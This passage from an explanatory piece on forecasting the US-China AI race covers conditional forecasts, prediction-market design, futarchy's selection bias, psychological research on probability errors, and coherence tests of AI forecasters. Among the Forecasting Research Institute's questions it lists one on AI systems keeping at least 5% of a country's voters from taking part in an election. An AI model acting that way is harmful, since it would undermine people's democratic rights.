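Weights from another survey give an idea of how much this matters. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The averages were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Writing *m* for the risk by 2100 after moderate progress, these weights give

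overall risk = 0.386 × 2% + 0.474 × *m* + 0.140 × 10%.

If *m* is 5%, the total is about 4.5%. The total ranges from 3.1% to 6.9% as *m* goes from 2% to 10%. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and slow progress 10% would get about 7.2% with *m* still at 5%. These figures are only illustrations, because the economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and were not the people who estimated the risk. A group's medians also need not obey the law of total probability, even if every member's forecasts do.

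Karger and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by asking each participant for an overall forecast, a forecast for each scenario and the probability of each scenario. The median economist expected growth in the late 2040s to be 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% after rapid AI progress. With these answers, the researchers could also study why experts disagreed, which overall forecasts alone would not have shown. They found that most of the disagreement about the long run concerned what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it concerned how quickly AI would improve.

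### How a conditional forecast gets a score

A reader can check a set of forecasts for coherence before any of the events happen. Karger and colleagues tested whether each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and whether the overall forecast was compatible with the conditional ones. When a check failed, they offered the participant a chance to revise.

An incoherent answer can also be useful. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert who first gives an event a 10% chance. The expert then estimates the probability of a second, related event, and the probability of the first event with and without it. Together, these estimates imply a 13% chance for the first event. For example, the second event might have a 20% chance and raise the probability of the first from 5% to 45%, which gives 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 5% = 13%. Molly treats the gap between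 10% and 13% as a sign that the second event was worth considering.

Coherent forecasts can still be wrong. Checking them requires resolving the question, which means deciding how it came out under rules fixed in advance. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains how this works for a pair of linked questions. In its example, forecasters gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the market, and 44% if it did not. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores only the 44% forecast, so the 56% forecast is never tested. Metaculus also suggests pairs in which one factor drives both events, so its conditional forecasts don't have to imply that the condition causes the outcome.

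A race forecast can go untested in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives the US a 90% chance of being first if transformative AI arrives before 2029 and a 50% chance if it arrives after January 2037. If it arrives in 2040, only the 50% forecast is scored. If the chance of arrival before 2029 is 28%, there is a 72% chance that the 90% forecast will never be scored. Forecasters can therefore give extreme probabilities under unlikely conditions with little risk to their reputations. Even if the condition holds, there is only one race to judge by, and an outcome correctly given a 90% chance still fails to happen one time in ten.

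Forecasters can replace the conditional question with two ordinary ones by estimating the chance that transformative AI arrives before 2029, and the chance that it arrives before 2029 and the US builds it. Both questions resolve by the deadline even if transformative AI hasn't arrived, and dividing the second estimate by the first gives the conditional probability. The result is unreliable when the condition is improbable, because small errors then change it a lot and few people can forecast to within one percentage point. If the two estimates are 5% and 4%, the conditional probability is 80%, but changing the 4% to 3% lowers it to 60%.

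The condition has to be clear enough that readers can later find out whether it happened. In 2026, for example, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, gave a 39% chance that the US would place more than 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July. Their median date for the end of hostilities was 12 August if the troops went in and 30 May if they did not.

The same group forecast artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, under a looser condition. The forecasters assumed no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or by the developers themselves. Their five median dates were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2040, four of the five could point to some safety rule or postponed training run and argue that the condition had failed. To prevent such arguments, the forecast would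 need to define how much delay counts as a slowdown. It would also need to include a probability for the condition, as LEAP's eighth wave did for its AGI question. The median expert there gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it did.

### Two questions about who comes first

Resolution rules can also give a question a different meaning from its title. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?*, a small prediction market where people bet play money, was priced at 60%. Someone who saw only the title and price might conclude that China had a 60% chance of being first, or that the US did.

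The market resolves YES if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030 and NO otherwise. The 60% is therefore the estimated probability that at least one of them will announce AGI by then, and it contains no information about which. An announcement counts even if scientists dispute it, so the market doesn't quite measure the arrival of AGI. There has also been hardly any trading, so the price isn't strong evidence even about whether an announcement will happen.

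The Metaculus question on who will develop the first AGI comes much closer to measuring beliefs about leadership alone. It opened in August 2025 and closes at the end of 2075. On multiple-choice questions, Metaculus requires each forecaster's probabilities to add up to 100%, so a forecaster who raises one developer's chance must lower another's. Because the question runs for fifty years, a forecaster who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2030 doesn't have to lower every developer's chance, as they would with a 2030 deadline.

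Even a deadline fifty years away can affect what a forecast means. If a question about who will build AGI first is cancelled when nobody has built it by 2075, its probabilities are conditional on arrival by then, but if "nobody" is one of the options, they are unconditional. A forecaster who doubts that AGI will arrive this century would give very different answers under the two rules.

Because the deadline is long, forecasters also have to wait for a score, perhaps for the rest of their lives. The Manifold question will resolve by the start of 2031, but it could resolve YES without settling who is ahead.

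### Whether conditional markets can guide decisions

The difference between evidential and causal conditions matters most when people want to use forecasts to make decisions. In a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed comparing the probability of war if the US moved troops with the probability if it didn't, both of which a market could estimate. Traders in such a market buy a contract that pays $1 if war breaks out, and get their money back if the condition doesn't hold. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy".

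The blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that conditional prediction markets estimate P(A|B), the probability of A given that B happens, while a decision-maker needs P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if they bring B about. For example, traders might expect Tesla's share price to be lower if its board fires Elon Musk, even if firing him would help the company. They may see the firing as evidence that the board hates Musk enough to damage Tesla in other ways. Dynomight credits Anders_H's 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* with the first general statement of the problem.

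Dynomight uses an example with two coins to challenge the idea that letting the market make the decision would remove hidden motives like the board's. Everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads, so coin A is the better choice by one percentage point. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

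But suppose traders expect to learn before the market closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the flip will go ahead and each contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. Buyers of B at any price below $1 therefore can't lose money and might make some, so its price rises towards $1 while A stays at about 60 cents. The high price is a correct conditional probability, because coin B almost always lands heads *if the market chooses it*, but it is a bad guide for someone who has to choose a coin before learning which way B lands.

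Bolton Bailey tried this with a real market in which the truth about coin B was revealed 24 hours before the close. Traders bid B's price far above A's, as Dynomight had predicted. By the close they knew what coin B was, and the prices pointed to the right coin. Dynomight then described a version in which the market might close at any time, with the truth equally likely to come out before or after. In that version, B's calculated price is about 74 cents until the truth comes out, so if the market closes first, the wrong coin is chosen.

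In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that prices in both versions would be badly biased. Hanson thinks this bias, which the 2002 talk had called "decision selection bias", arises only when new information comes out after prices form but before the decision, and that a well-designed market can avoid it. For the coin market that might close at any time, Hanson would open a new market just before each possible decision, where the choices are coin A, coin B, or wait.

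Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives further remedies. Decision-makers can trade in the market themselves or publish their information shortly before they decide. They can also leave some decisions to chance, for example by randomly rejecting 5% of the changes they would otherwise have adopted. Hanson thinks serious bias is rare because it requires an unlucky relationship between the values of the two options.

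In the export-control example, suppose officials have secret intelligence about how close China is, and traders don't. Traders would price an American win at 66 cents if Washington tightens controls and 74 cents if it doesn't. Anyone who followed the market would leave the controls alone and lower the chance of an American win by ten percentage points. Publishing the intelligence would correct this bias. If it showed that China was close behind, the prices would move to 60 cents with tighter controls and 50 cents without, and anyone who followed them would correctly tighten controls.

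Randomly rejecting some approved controls would also work, provided that the market was specifically conditional on random rejection. China is close behind in 80% of the cases in which Washington approves tighter controls, and in the same share of the approvals that a lottery then cancels. The US would be first in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56% of the cancelled cases, compared with 66% when the controls go ahead, so comparing the two would show the full ten-point benefit. A market on all the cases without tighter controls would still price the US at about 73 cents, because very few of those cases would come from the lottery. One of Hanson's readers raised this point in response to the proposal.

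Hanson and Dynomight agree on more than their titles suggest. Dynomight thinks people should use conditional markets more, but treat the prices like any other observational statistics. Hanson accepts that the prices can mislead, but disputes how hard this is to prevent. Hanson's remedies look practical in a company that runs its own market and announces when it will decide, but they fit the AI race poorly. Governments rarely publish their intelligence on a rival before they act, and are unlikely to cancel export controls by lottery. Traders might also have to wait decades to be paid.

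This kind of remedy is unavailable when the condition is an arrival date, because there is no single decision to announce or randomize. A market on whether the US will be first if transformative AI arrives before 2029 would give an evidential probability. Someone who only wants to predict the winner could use that price directly, but a government deciding whether to speed up AI would need separate evidence about how the arrival date itself affects who is first.

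## How well experts judge conditional probabilities

The race tables assume that a forecaster can estimate the US's chance of being first in each arrival window, and that their overall estimate agrees with those figures. Experiments show that people find this hard. Their answers often break the rules of probability, and they sometimes answer a different question from the one asked. Researchers disagree about why. The cause matters because averaging many experts' answers removes some kinds of error but not others.

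### Confusing a conditional with its reverse

A common mistake is to give P(B|A) when the question asks for P(A|B). Psychologists often demonstrate it with a problem about breast cancer. Suppose 1% of women screened have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. How likely is a woman with a positive test to have cancer? Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so the answer is 8 out of 103, or just under 8%. Most people say close to 80%, which is the probability of a positive test given cancer.

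The reversal fits the usual answer better than the explanation that people ignore how rare the disease is, because someone who did only that would answer 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.096), or 89%. Someone who reverses both questions will give an 80% chance that the woman has cancer and a 9.6% chance that she doesn't, which add up to only 89.6%. In one experiment, 45 people estimated both probabilities for a series of problems of this type, and the reversed probabilities predicted how far the sum of their answers would be from 100%.

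Forecasters can make the same mistake with news about the race. Suppose a forecaster gives China a 20% chance of being first and the US 80%. The forecaster also thinks a Chinese model has an 80% chance of topping a well-known coding test within the next year if China is going to win, and a 40% chance even if the US is going to win, because rankings change often. If a Chinese model tops the test, China's chance of being first rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or 33%. A forecaster who jumps to 80% because the result is what we'd expect if China were winning has mistaken the chance of that result if China is going to win for the chance that China will win.

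Professional training doesn't necessarily prevent people from confusing the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. British and American intelligence agencies teach a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that the method doesn't clearly define "consistent", so an analyst could take it to mean either probability.

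### Analysts whose probabilities add up to too much

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. The analysts read about a fictional region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. They learned each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was within that tribe. They then judged how likely a detained person with a given set of characteristics was to belong to each tribe.

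The person had to belong to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. The totals averaged 154% among analysts who used no particular method and 177% among those who had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The difference between the groups could have been chance, but the method clearly didn't solve the problem. When the same analysts judged only whether the person was friendly or hostile, their two probabilities added up to an average of 98% and 95% in the two groups.

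Psychologists call this an unpacking effect, because people assign more probability to an event once someone splits it into parts. The effect was larger still in two experiments that Mandel published in 2005. Undergraduates' forecasts of terrorism by al-Qaeda and of terrorism by anyone else added up to 2.4 times the forecast for terrorism as a whole.

A forecaster who judges each arrival window separately faces a similar task. If the first forecaster in the race tables inflated the probabilities of all four windows as much as the 154% group did, the law of total probability would give the US a 110% chance of being first. That number is obviously wrong, but a smaller inflation could easily go unnoticed. The remedy is to make forecasters divide 100% among the windows, as Metaculus does with the options in its multiple-choice questions. No such rule exists for the conditional probabilities,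 because the US's chances in the different windows don't have to add up to a particular total.

### Systematic error or random noise

Since the 1970s, most psychologists have followed Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in attributing such errors to heuristics, mental shortcuts that often work but fail in predictable ways. If people judge a conditional probability by a shortcut, many of them should err in the same direction, as they do in the cancer problem, and asking more people won't correct the error.

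Costello and Watts (2012) propose in *Surprisingly Rational* that people reason correctly but with noise. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling past cases and counting those in which the event happened, but misreads each case with some small probability *d*. The average estimate of P(A) is then

(1 − 2*d*) × P(A) + *d*.

If *d* is 10%, a belief of 90% produces an average estimate of 82%, a belief of 5% produces 14%, and a belief of 50% is unchanged. Random misreadings therefore shift average estimates consistently towards 50%. They also explain unpacking, because they raise the estimate for each part of a divided event separately.

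In *A model of conditional probability judgment*, Costello and Watts (2016) extended the model to conditional probabilities. To estimate P(A|B), a person collects the cases that look like B and counts how many of them also look like A. Some of the collected cases aren't really B, so the estimate shifts towards P(A|not-B) as well as towards 50%. The shift is larger when B is rare, because the wrongly collected cases then make up a larger share of the total.

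Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the pull towards 50% as a sensible precaution. People can recall or imagine only a few cases, and a small sample often gives extreme results. Someone who imagines eight ways the race could go, and sees the US win all eight, shouldn't conclude that the US is certain to win. The model adds a number β to both the count of cases where the event happens and the count where it doesn't. With β = 1, this person answers (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%. For simple events, this has the same average effect as noise, with *d* equal to β / (*N* + 2β), where *N* is the number of cases. The effect differs for conditionals, because Zhu and colleagues assume that people imagine only cases in which B holds, so they never count other cases by mistake.

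The next table applies both models to the first forecaster in the gentler race table. Here *d* is 10%, which corresponds to eight cases and β = 1.

| | Underlying belief | Average answer with noise | Average answer from the Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival before January 2029 | 28% | 32% | 32% |
| US first, given arrival by then | 90% | 77% | 82% |
| US first, given later arrival | 64% | 62% | 61% |
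| US first overall | 71% | 67% | 67% |

Both models shrink the difference between an early and a late race, from 26 percentage points to 15 with noise and 21 with the sampler. If either is right, forecasters who think the US will win "especially if it comes soon" may understate how much an early arrival improves its chances. With noise, the distortion is larger when the condition is unlikely. If the chance of arrival before 2029 were only 5%, and the first forecaster still believed the US had a 90% chance of winning an early race and a 71% chance overall, the average answer for an early race would fall to 71% with noise but only to 82% with the sampler.

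The numbers in the noise column also satisfy the law of total probability exactly, so a coherence check would not detect that none of them matches what the forecaster believes.

Costello and Watts tested their prediction on 60 computer science students in Dublin, who estimated ten probabilities for each of five pairs of weather events, such as "cold" and "rainy". When the researchers combined each student's conditional answers by the law of total probability and compared the result with the direct estimate, the differences averaged within two points of zero. But the individual differences had a standard deviation of 20 points, so a group's average can look coherent even when few of its members are.

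The students also judged the chance of two events happening together to be 10 to 14 points higher than the product of their own P(A|B) and P(B). This matters for the suggestion to ask for P(A and B) and P(B) instead of P(A|B) and then divide, because dividing by P(B) magnifies any error in the joint probability. If P(B) is 50%, a joint probability that is 12 points too high makes the calculated P(A|B) 24 points too high.

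To test the two models against each other, Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about pairs of events that nearly always go together, one pair rare in England ("icy" and "frosty") and one common ("normal" and "typical"). The noise model predicts that certain combinations of the answers will average zero for any pair. The sampler predicts averages above zero for the rare pair and below zero for the common one, and seven of the eight combinations matched that prediction. With 84 other students and less closely related events, the averages were near zero, which fits both models. The sampler fit most students' average answers better in both experiments. For individual answers, which model fit better depended on how many cases the researchers assumed people draw, and the noise model did better in the second experiment when they allowed 24 or more.

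The evidence slightly favours the sampler for conditional probabilities, but it comes from students judging the probability of familiar weather. Transformative AI has never arrived, so forecasters have to imagine its arrival rather than recall past cases, perhaps by going through the same two or three scenarios each time.

Neither model explains why people answer 80% to the cancer problem, because this kind of noise can pull an average estimate from 8% towards 50% but not beyond it. Costello and Watts acknowledge that their model leaves many other biases unexplained. Experts' answers probably contain both noise and misreadings. Averaging them removes much of the scatter, but it doesn't remove the pull towards 50% or a misreading that most of the experts share.

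### Repairing an incoherent forecast

To find out whether a forecaster is coherent, someone has to ask for one more number than the arithmetic requires. Let B be arrival before January 2037 and A be an American win, and suppose for simplicity that transformative AI arrives eventually. A forecaster gives the following answers:

- P(B) = 60%
- P(A|B) = 80%
- P(A|not-B) = 50%
- P(A) = 85%

The overall probability is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it must lie between 50% and 80%. The first three answers imply 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%. The stated 85% is outside the possible range, so changing only P(B), the chance of early arrival, can't make the answers consistent.

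One repair is to replace the forecaster's four numbers with the closest coherent set. Closeness means ordinary geometric distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number.

| | Stated | Nearest coherent set |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival before January 2037 | 60% | 63% |
| US first, given arrival by then | 80% | 87% |
| US first, given later arrival | 50% | 54% |
| US first overall | 85% | 75% |

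The distance, 0.13, measures the forecaster's incoherence. Anyone combining a group's forecasts can use this measure to give incoherent members less influence. Mandel and colleagues weighted each judge by *e* to the power of −5 times the distance, which gives a weight of 1 to a perfectly coherent judge and about 0.51 to this forecaster.

When probabilities only have to add up to 100%, replacing a set that doesn't with the nearest set that does guarantees a better score. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, an analyst gives four tribes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. Subtracting five percentage points from each gives the nearest set that adds up to 100%, and this lowers the sum of the squared errors by 0.01 whichever tribe is correct.

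The race repair has no such guarantee. If transformative AI arrives after January 2037 and the US builds it first, the squared errors on the three questions that resolve total 0.63 for the original answers and 0.68 for the repaired ones. The repair also treats all four answers as equally doubtful. Perhaps the forecaster had an early race in mind when giving the 85%, in which case the other three answers were fine and the overall figure should be 68%. Going back to ask the forecaster, as Karger and colleagues did in their survey of economists, could reveal this. The calculation instead raises an 80% that the forecaster may have thought about carefully.

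There is good evidence that making people's probabilities coherent improves their accuracy, but the evidence for giving more weight to coherent people is mixed. Mandel and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy, in which making people's answers to general knowledge questions coherent improved accuracy, and giving coherent people more weight improved it substantially further. Among the 50 analysts, making each person's probabilities coherent cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, and averaging all 50 adjusted sets cut it to 9. Weighting the analysts by coherence did slightly worse than a plain average.

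Those gains are weaker evidence of the analysts' insight than they seem. The correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, so anyone who answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by an average of only 13.5 points, less than the average analyst after the repair. That answer is also perfectly coherent and would receive full weight. The average of the analysts' answers did contain real knowledge, since it was more accurate than answering 25% for every tribe and ranked the tribes more accurately as the group grew.

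Averaging experts' conditional probabilities can also produce contradictory forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives early arrival an 80% chance and the US a 90% chance of winning an early race, while another says 20% and 60%. Both give the US a 50% chance in a late race. Their overall probabilities of a US win are 82% and 52%, and each forecaster is coherent. But averaging each answer separately implies a 62.5% overall chance of a US win, while the average of the two overall probabilities is 67%. The contradiction disappears if the joint probabilities of early arrival and a US win are averaged first, then divided by the average probability of early arrival. This gives the US an 84% chance in an early race instead of 75%, because the forecaster who expects an early race gets more weight.

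### Asking directly how two quantities are related

A forecaster could instead state how strongly the arrival date and the American lead are connected. In two experiments, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six ways of asking people to judge such a connection in *Assessing dependence*. Asking directly for a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, was the most accurate. People also found it easiest, and unlike some of the other methods, it didn't produce mathematically impossible answers. Averaging the results of several methods could help further. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found in *Multiple Methods* that adding experts and adding methods can both improve accuracy, though each addition helps less than the one before.

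This suits questions about quantities, such as the arrival year and the size of the lead in months when transformative AI arrives. It works less well for yes-or-no events. In the gentler race table, the correlation between arrival before 2029 and an American win is only about 0.26, even though the US's chance is 26 percentage points higher in an early race. Given the overall probabilities in that table, the correlation couldn't exceed 0.40, the value at which the US would be certain to win an early race. A forecaster who felt that the two events were strongly linked and said 0.6 would have given an impossible answer. Few readers would know how to interpret a correlation of 0.26, so a forecaster who thinks in correlations should still convert them into conditional probabilities before publishing.

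### Choosing which conditions to ask about

A forecaster could attach thousands of conditions to a race forecast, but most would make no difference. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a method for finding the useful ones, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). A conditional tree is a diagram of events whose branches show how the forecast would change if each event did or didn't happen.

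The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a human population below 5,000. They then named events that would change that probability a lot and that they considered at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. From these interviews the researchers wrote 75 questions with precise rules. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something like keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

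Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would think extinction was if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their mind, so a question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores low.

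A simplified version of the measure, the average number of points by which the answer would move the forecast, shows why. Suppose a forecaster gives the US a 71% chance of being first. The forecaster also sees a 20% chance that China will mass-produce advanced chips without ASML's machines by 2030, which would lower the US's chance to 51%. To be coherent, the forecaster must raise the US's chance to 76% if China doesn't manage it. The forecast will therefore move by 20 points with probability 20% and by 5 points with probability 80%, an average of 8. Now take an event with a 1% chance that would cut the US's chance from 71% to 11%. The drop would be much larger, but the average movement is only about 1.2 points.

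McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

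The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible, and the best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. So knowing the answer to even the best question would leave most of the uncertainty about extinction unresolved.

Eight people is a very small group, and they quickly made difficult judgements about unlikely, distant events. The sites' users hadn't chosen their questions to learn about extinction, so a large advantage over them isn't surprising. The experts seemed to care more than the superforecasters about whether AI had been aligned, that is, made to act as its developers intend. But all the experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference might come from their views rather than their skills. The scores also depend on what people say they would think after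 an event, which the researchers hope to check once questions start resolving in 2030.

The method is useful for forecasting the race mainly because it produces conditions that someone can check within a few years, long before anyone knows who was first. It requires considerable resources, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions.

### The coherence of AI forecasters

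Developers and researchers now also use AI models as forecasters, and it is much easier to ask a model the same question many times than an expert. In October 2026, Potash's *Latent Coherence* tested whether seven models' estimates follow the law of total probability. In one type of problem, a model sees a claim reported by a news source, along with the source's track record. In separate chats, it estimates the probability that the claim is true, that the source is careful, that the claim is true if the source is careful, and that the claim is true if the source is careless. The last three estimates imply a value for the first.

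OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol missed the implied value by an average of 1.5 percentage points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. The least coherent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had an average gap equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%. More reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens (pieces of text) per answer, while three less coherent ones used thousands.

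Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which separates systematic error from noise more directly than the weather experiments could. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had the same average gap. GLM's gap mostly scattered around zero across wordings, so averaging several answers would reduce it, but Gemini's gap persisted, so asking again would not remove it.

In every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the value implied by the separate answers went with larger errors, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the gap doesn't show which one is wrong, and breaking a forecast into parts doesn't always improve it. When Gemini's gaps were large, the implied value was usually closer to the truth than the direct answer. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro,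 the direct answers were better on average.

The evidence comes from Potash's problems, which have exact answers, unlike forecasts of real events. For real events, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Paleka and colleagues that checked whether models' forecasts agreed across related questions, including conditional ones. Even models that reasoned at length were substantially inconsistent, and more consistent models made more accurate forecasts. Such checks can reasonably allow for some noise. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a version that treats each answer as an estimate from a limited number of trials, so a tiny discrepancy doesn't count as a failure.

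*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies coherence tests to forecasts of stock returns several years ahead, conditional on the company still being listed then. The same tests would work on a model's forecasts of the AI race. The result may depend on whether the model can see its earlier answers, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests models both in separate chats and within a single chat. Agreement within one chat is the weaker test because a model can adjust its last answer to fit the others, as can a human forecaster who fills in all four numbers on one page.

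## Conjunction errors, detailed scenarios and long chains of conditions

A forecast about the AI race often includes a story about how the outcome will happen. Someone might predict that China will blockade Taiwan, cut American companies off from their chips and then build transformative AI first. This story can't be more probable than the plain prediction that China will be first, because China is first in every future in which the story comes true. In general, P(A and B) can't exceed P(B). People make what psychologists call a conjunction error when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Professional forecasters make this error too.

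### An invasion of Poland

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

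The geometric mean of the answers, which keeps a few high answers from dominating, was 0.14% for the break in relations and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The break could have followed an invasion or many other crises, so it had to be at least as probable as the combination, but the forecasters rated it less than a third as probable.

None of them contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions. Tversky and Kahneman argue that judging one question alone is closer to everyday judgement than comparing the two directly. Someone who reads a detailed forecast about China and Taiwan rarely has the simpler forecast to compare it with.

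The invasion probably had this effect because it supplied a cause, which made a break in relations easier to picture. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are, and that the higher conditional probability raises their answer. Suppose a forecaster gives the invasion a 1% chance and a break a 30% chance if the invasion happens. The joint probability is 0.3%, but the 30% comes to mind first.

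Many people make the error even with both statements in front of them. In the best-known example, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than to be "a bank teller". On medical problems, an average of 91% of doctors ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

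Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was obvious. When graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two Linda statements directly, 36% made the error. The rate was 85% among doctoral students in decision science, who ranked the two statements within a list of eight.

### Whether the wording causes the error

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many of these people weren't reasoning badly. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible or credible, and the description of Linda would be pointless if the question were purely mathematical. They asked 18 students in Munich to explain what "probability" meant in the Linda problem. Of the 15 who had made the error, 12 gave no mathematical meaning.

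Other students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. None of 20 students made the error in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another. Part of the improvement came from asking for estimates instead of rankings, but most students who estimated a "probability" still made the error.

Those students saw both categories, but Kahneman and Tversky had found in 1996 that the error returned when separate groups estimated the number for each category. Hertwig replied that "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean women who are either, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean only people who are both.

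*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports experiments that Hertwig and Kahneman designed together to settle the matter, and that Barbara Mellers ran as a neutral arbiter. Each student estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. Hertwig expected the error to disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman expected it to remain. The experiments differed in how many unrelated categories, such as teachers, the students also had to judge. The table gives the average estimates from these experiments and from a much larger repetition in 2021.

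| | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (one other category) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Experiment 2 (no other categories) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Experiment 3 (five other categories) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 repetition (no other categories) | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman was right about the first and third experiments and Hertwig about the second. Both accepted that having other categories to compare makes the error more likely, but disagreed about why. Kahneman thought comparison encourages people to judge by resemblance, and a single question makes them think more carefully about the words. Hertwig pointed out that the other categories in the third experiment had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the one for "and are" almost unchanged.

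Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,032 participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021) and found the error with both phrases. That counts against the ambiguity of "and" as the main explanation. But they found no error in a second problem, about whether a rebellious son of artists was more likely to be a Republican or both a Republican and an artist. The error is therefore real but depends on the material, and its cause is still disputed. *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) argues that experiments used to attribute the error to evidence for the added detail failed to control for whether that detail was relevant to the conversation.

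These objections are weaker against the Istanbul result. The forecasters answered in percentages, so they are unlikely to have taken "probability" to mean plausibility. Some might have read "and" as "or", but that can't explain another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which the question didn't join the events with "and". In that experiment, 245 students judged the chance of a flood in 1983 that drowned more than 1,000 people. Those who read about a flood somewhere in North America gave 2.2% on average, while those who read about a Californian earthquake "causing a flood" gave 3.1%.

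The same research suggests that people make this error less often when they count cases instead of estimating percentages. When students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. The share fell to 25% when they estimated numbers out of 100 men, and to 11% when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A race forecaster could imagine 100 ways the next twenty years might go and count those in which China blockades Taiwan, those in which China develops transformative AI first, and those in which both happen.

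### Listing the possibilities

Adding a blockade to a Chinese win makes the event narrower, so its probability should fall or stay the same. Listing the ways China could win (by theft, by making more chips or by any other means) doesn't change the event, but it can make the event seem more probable. This is the unpacking effect, which inflated the intelligence analysts' probabilities.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

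s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

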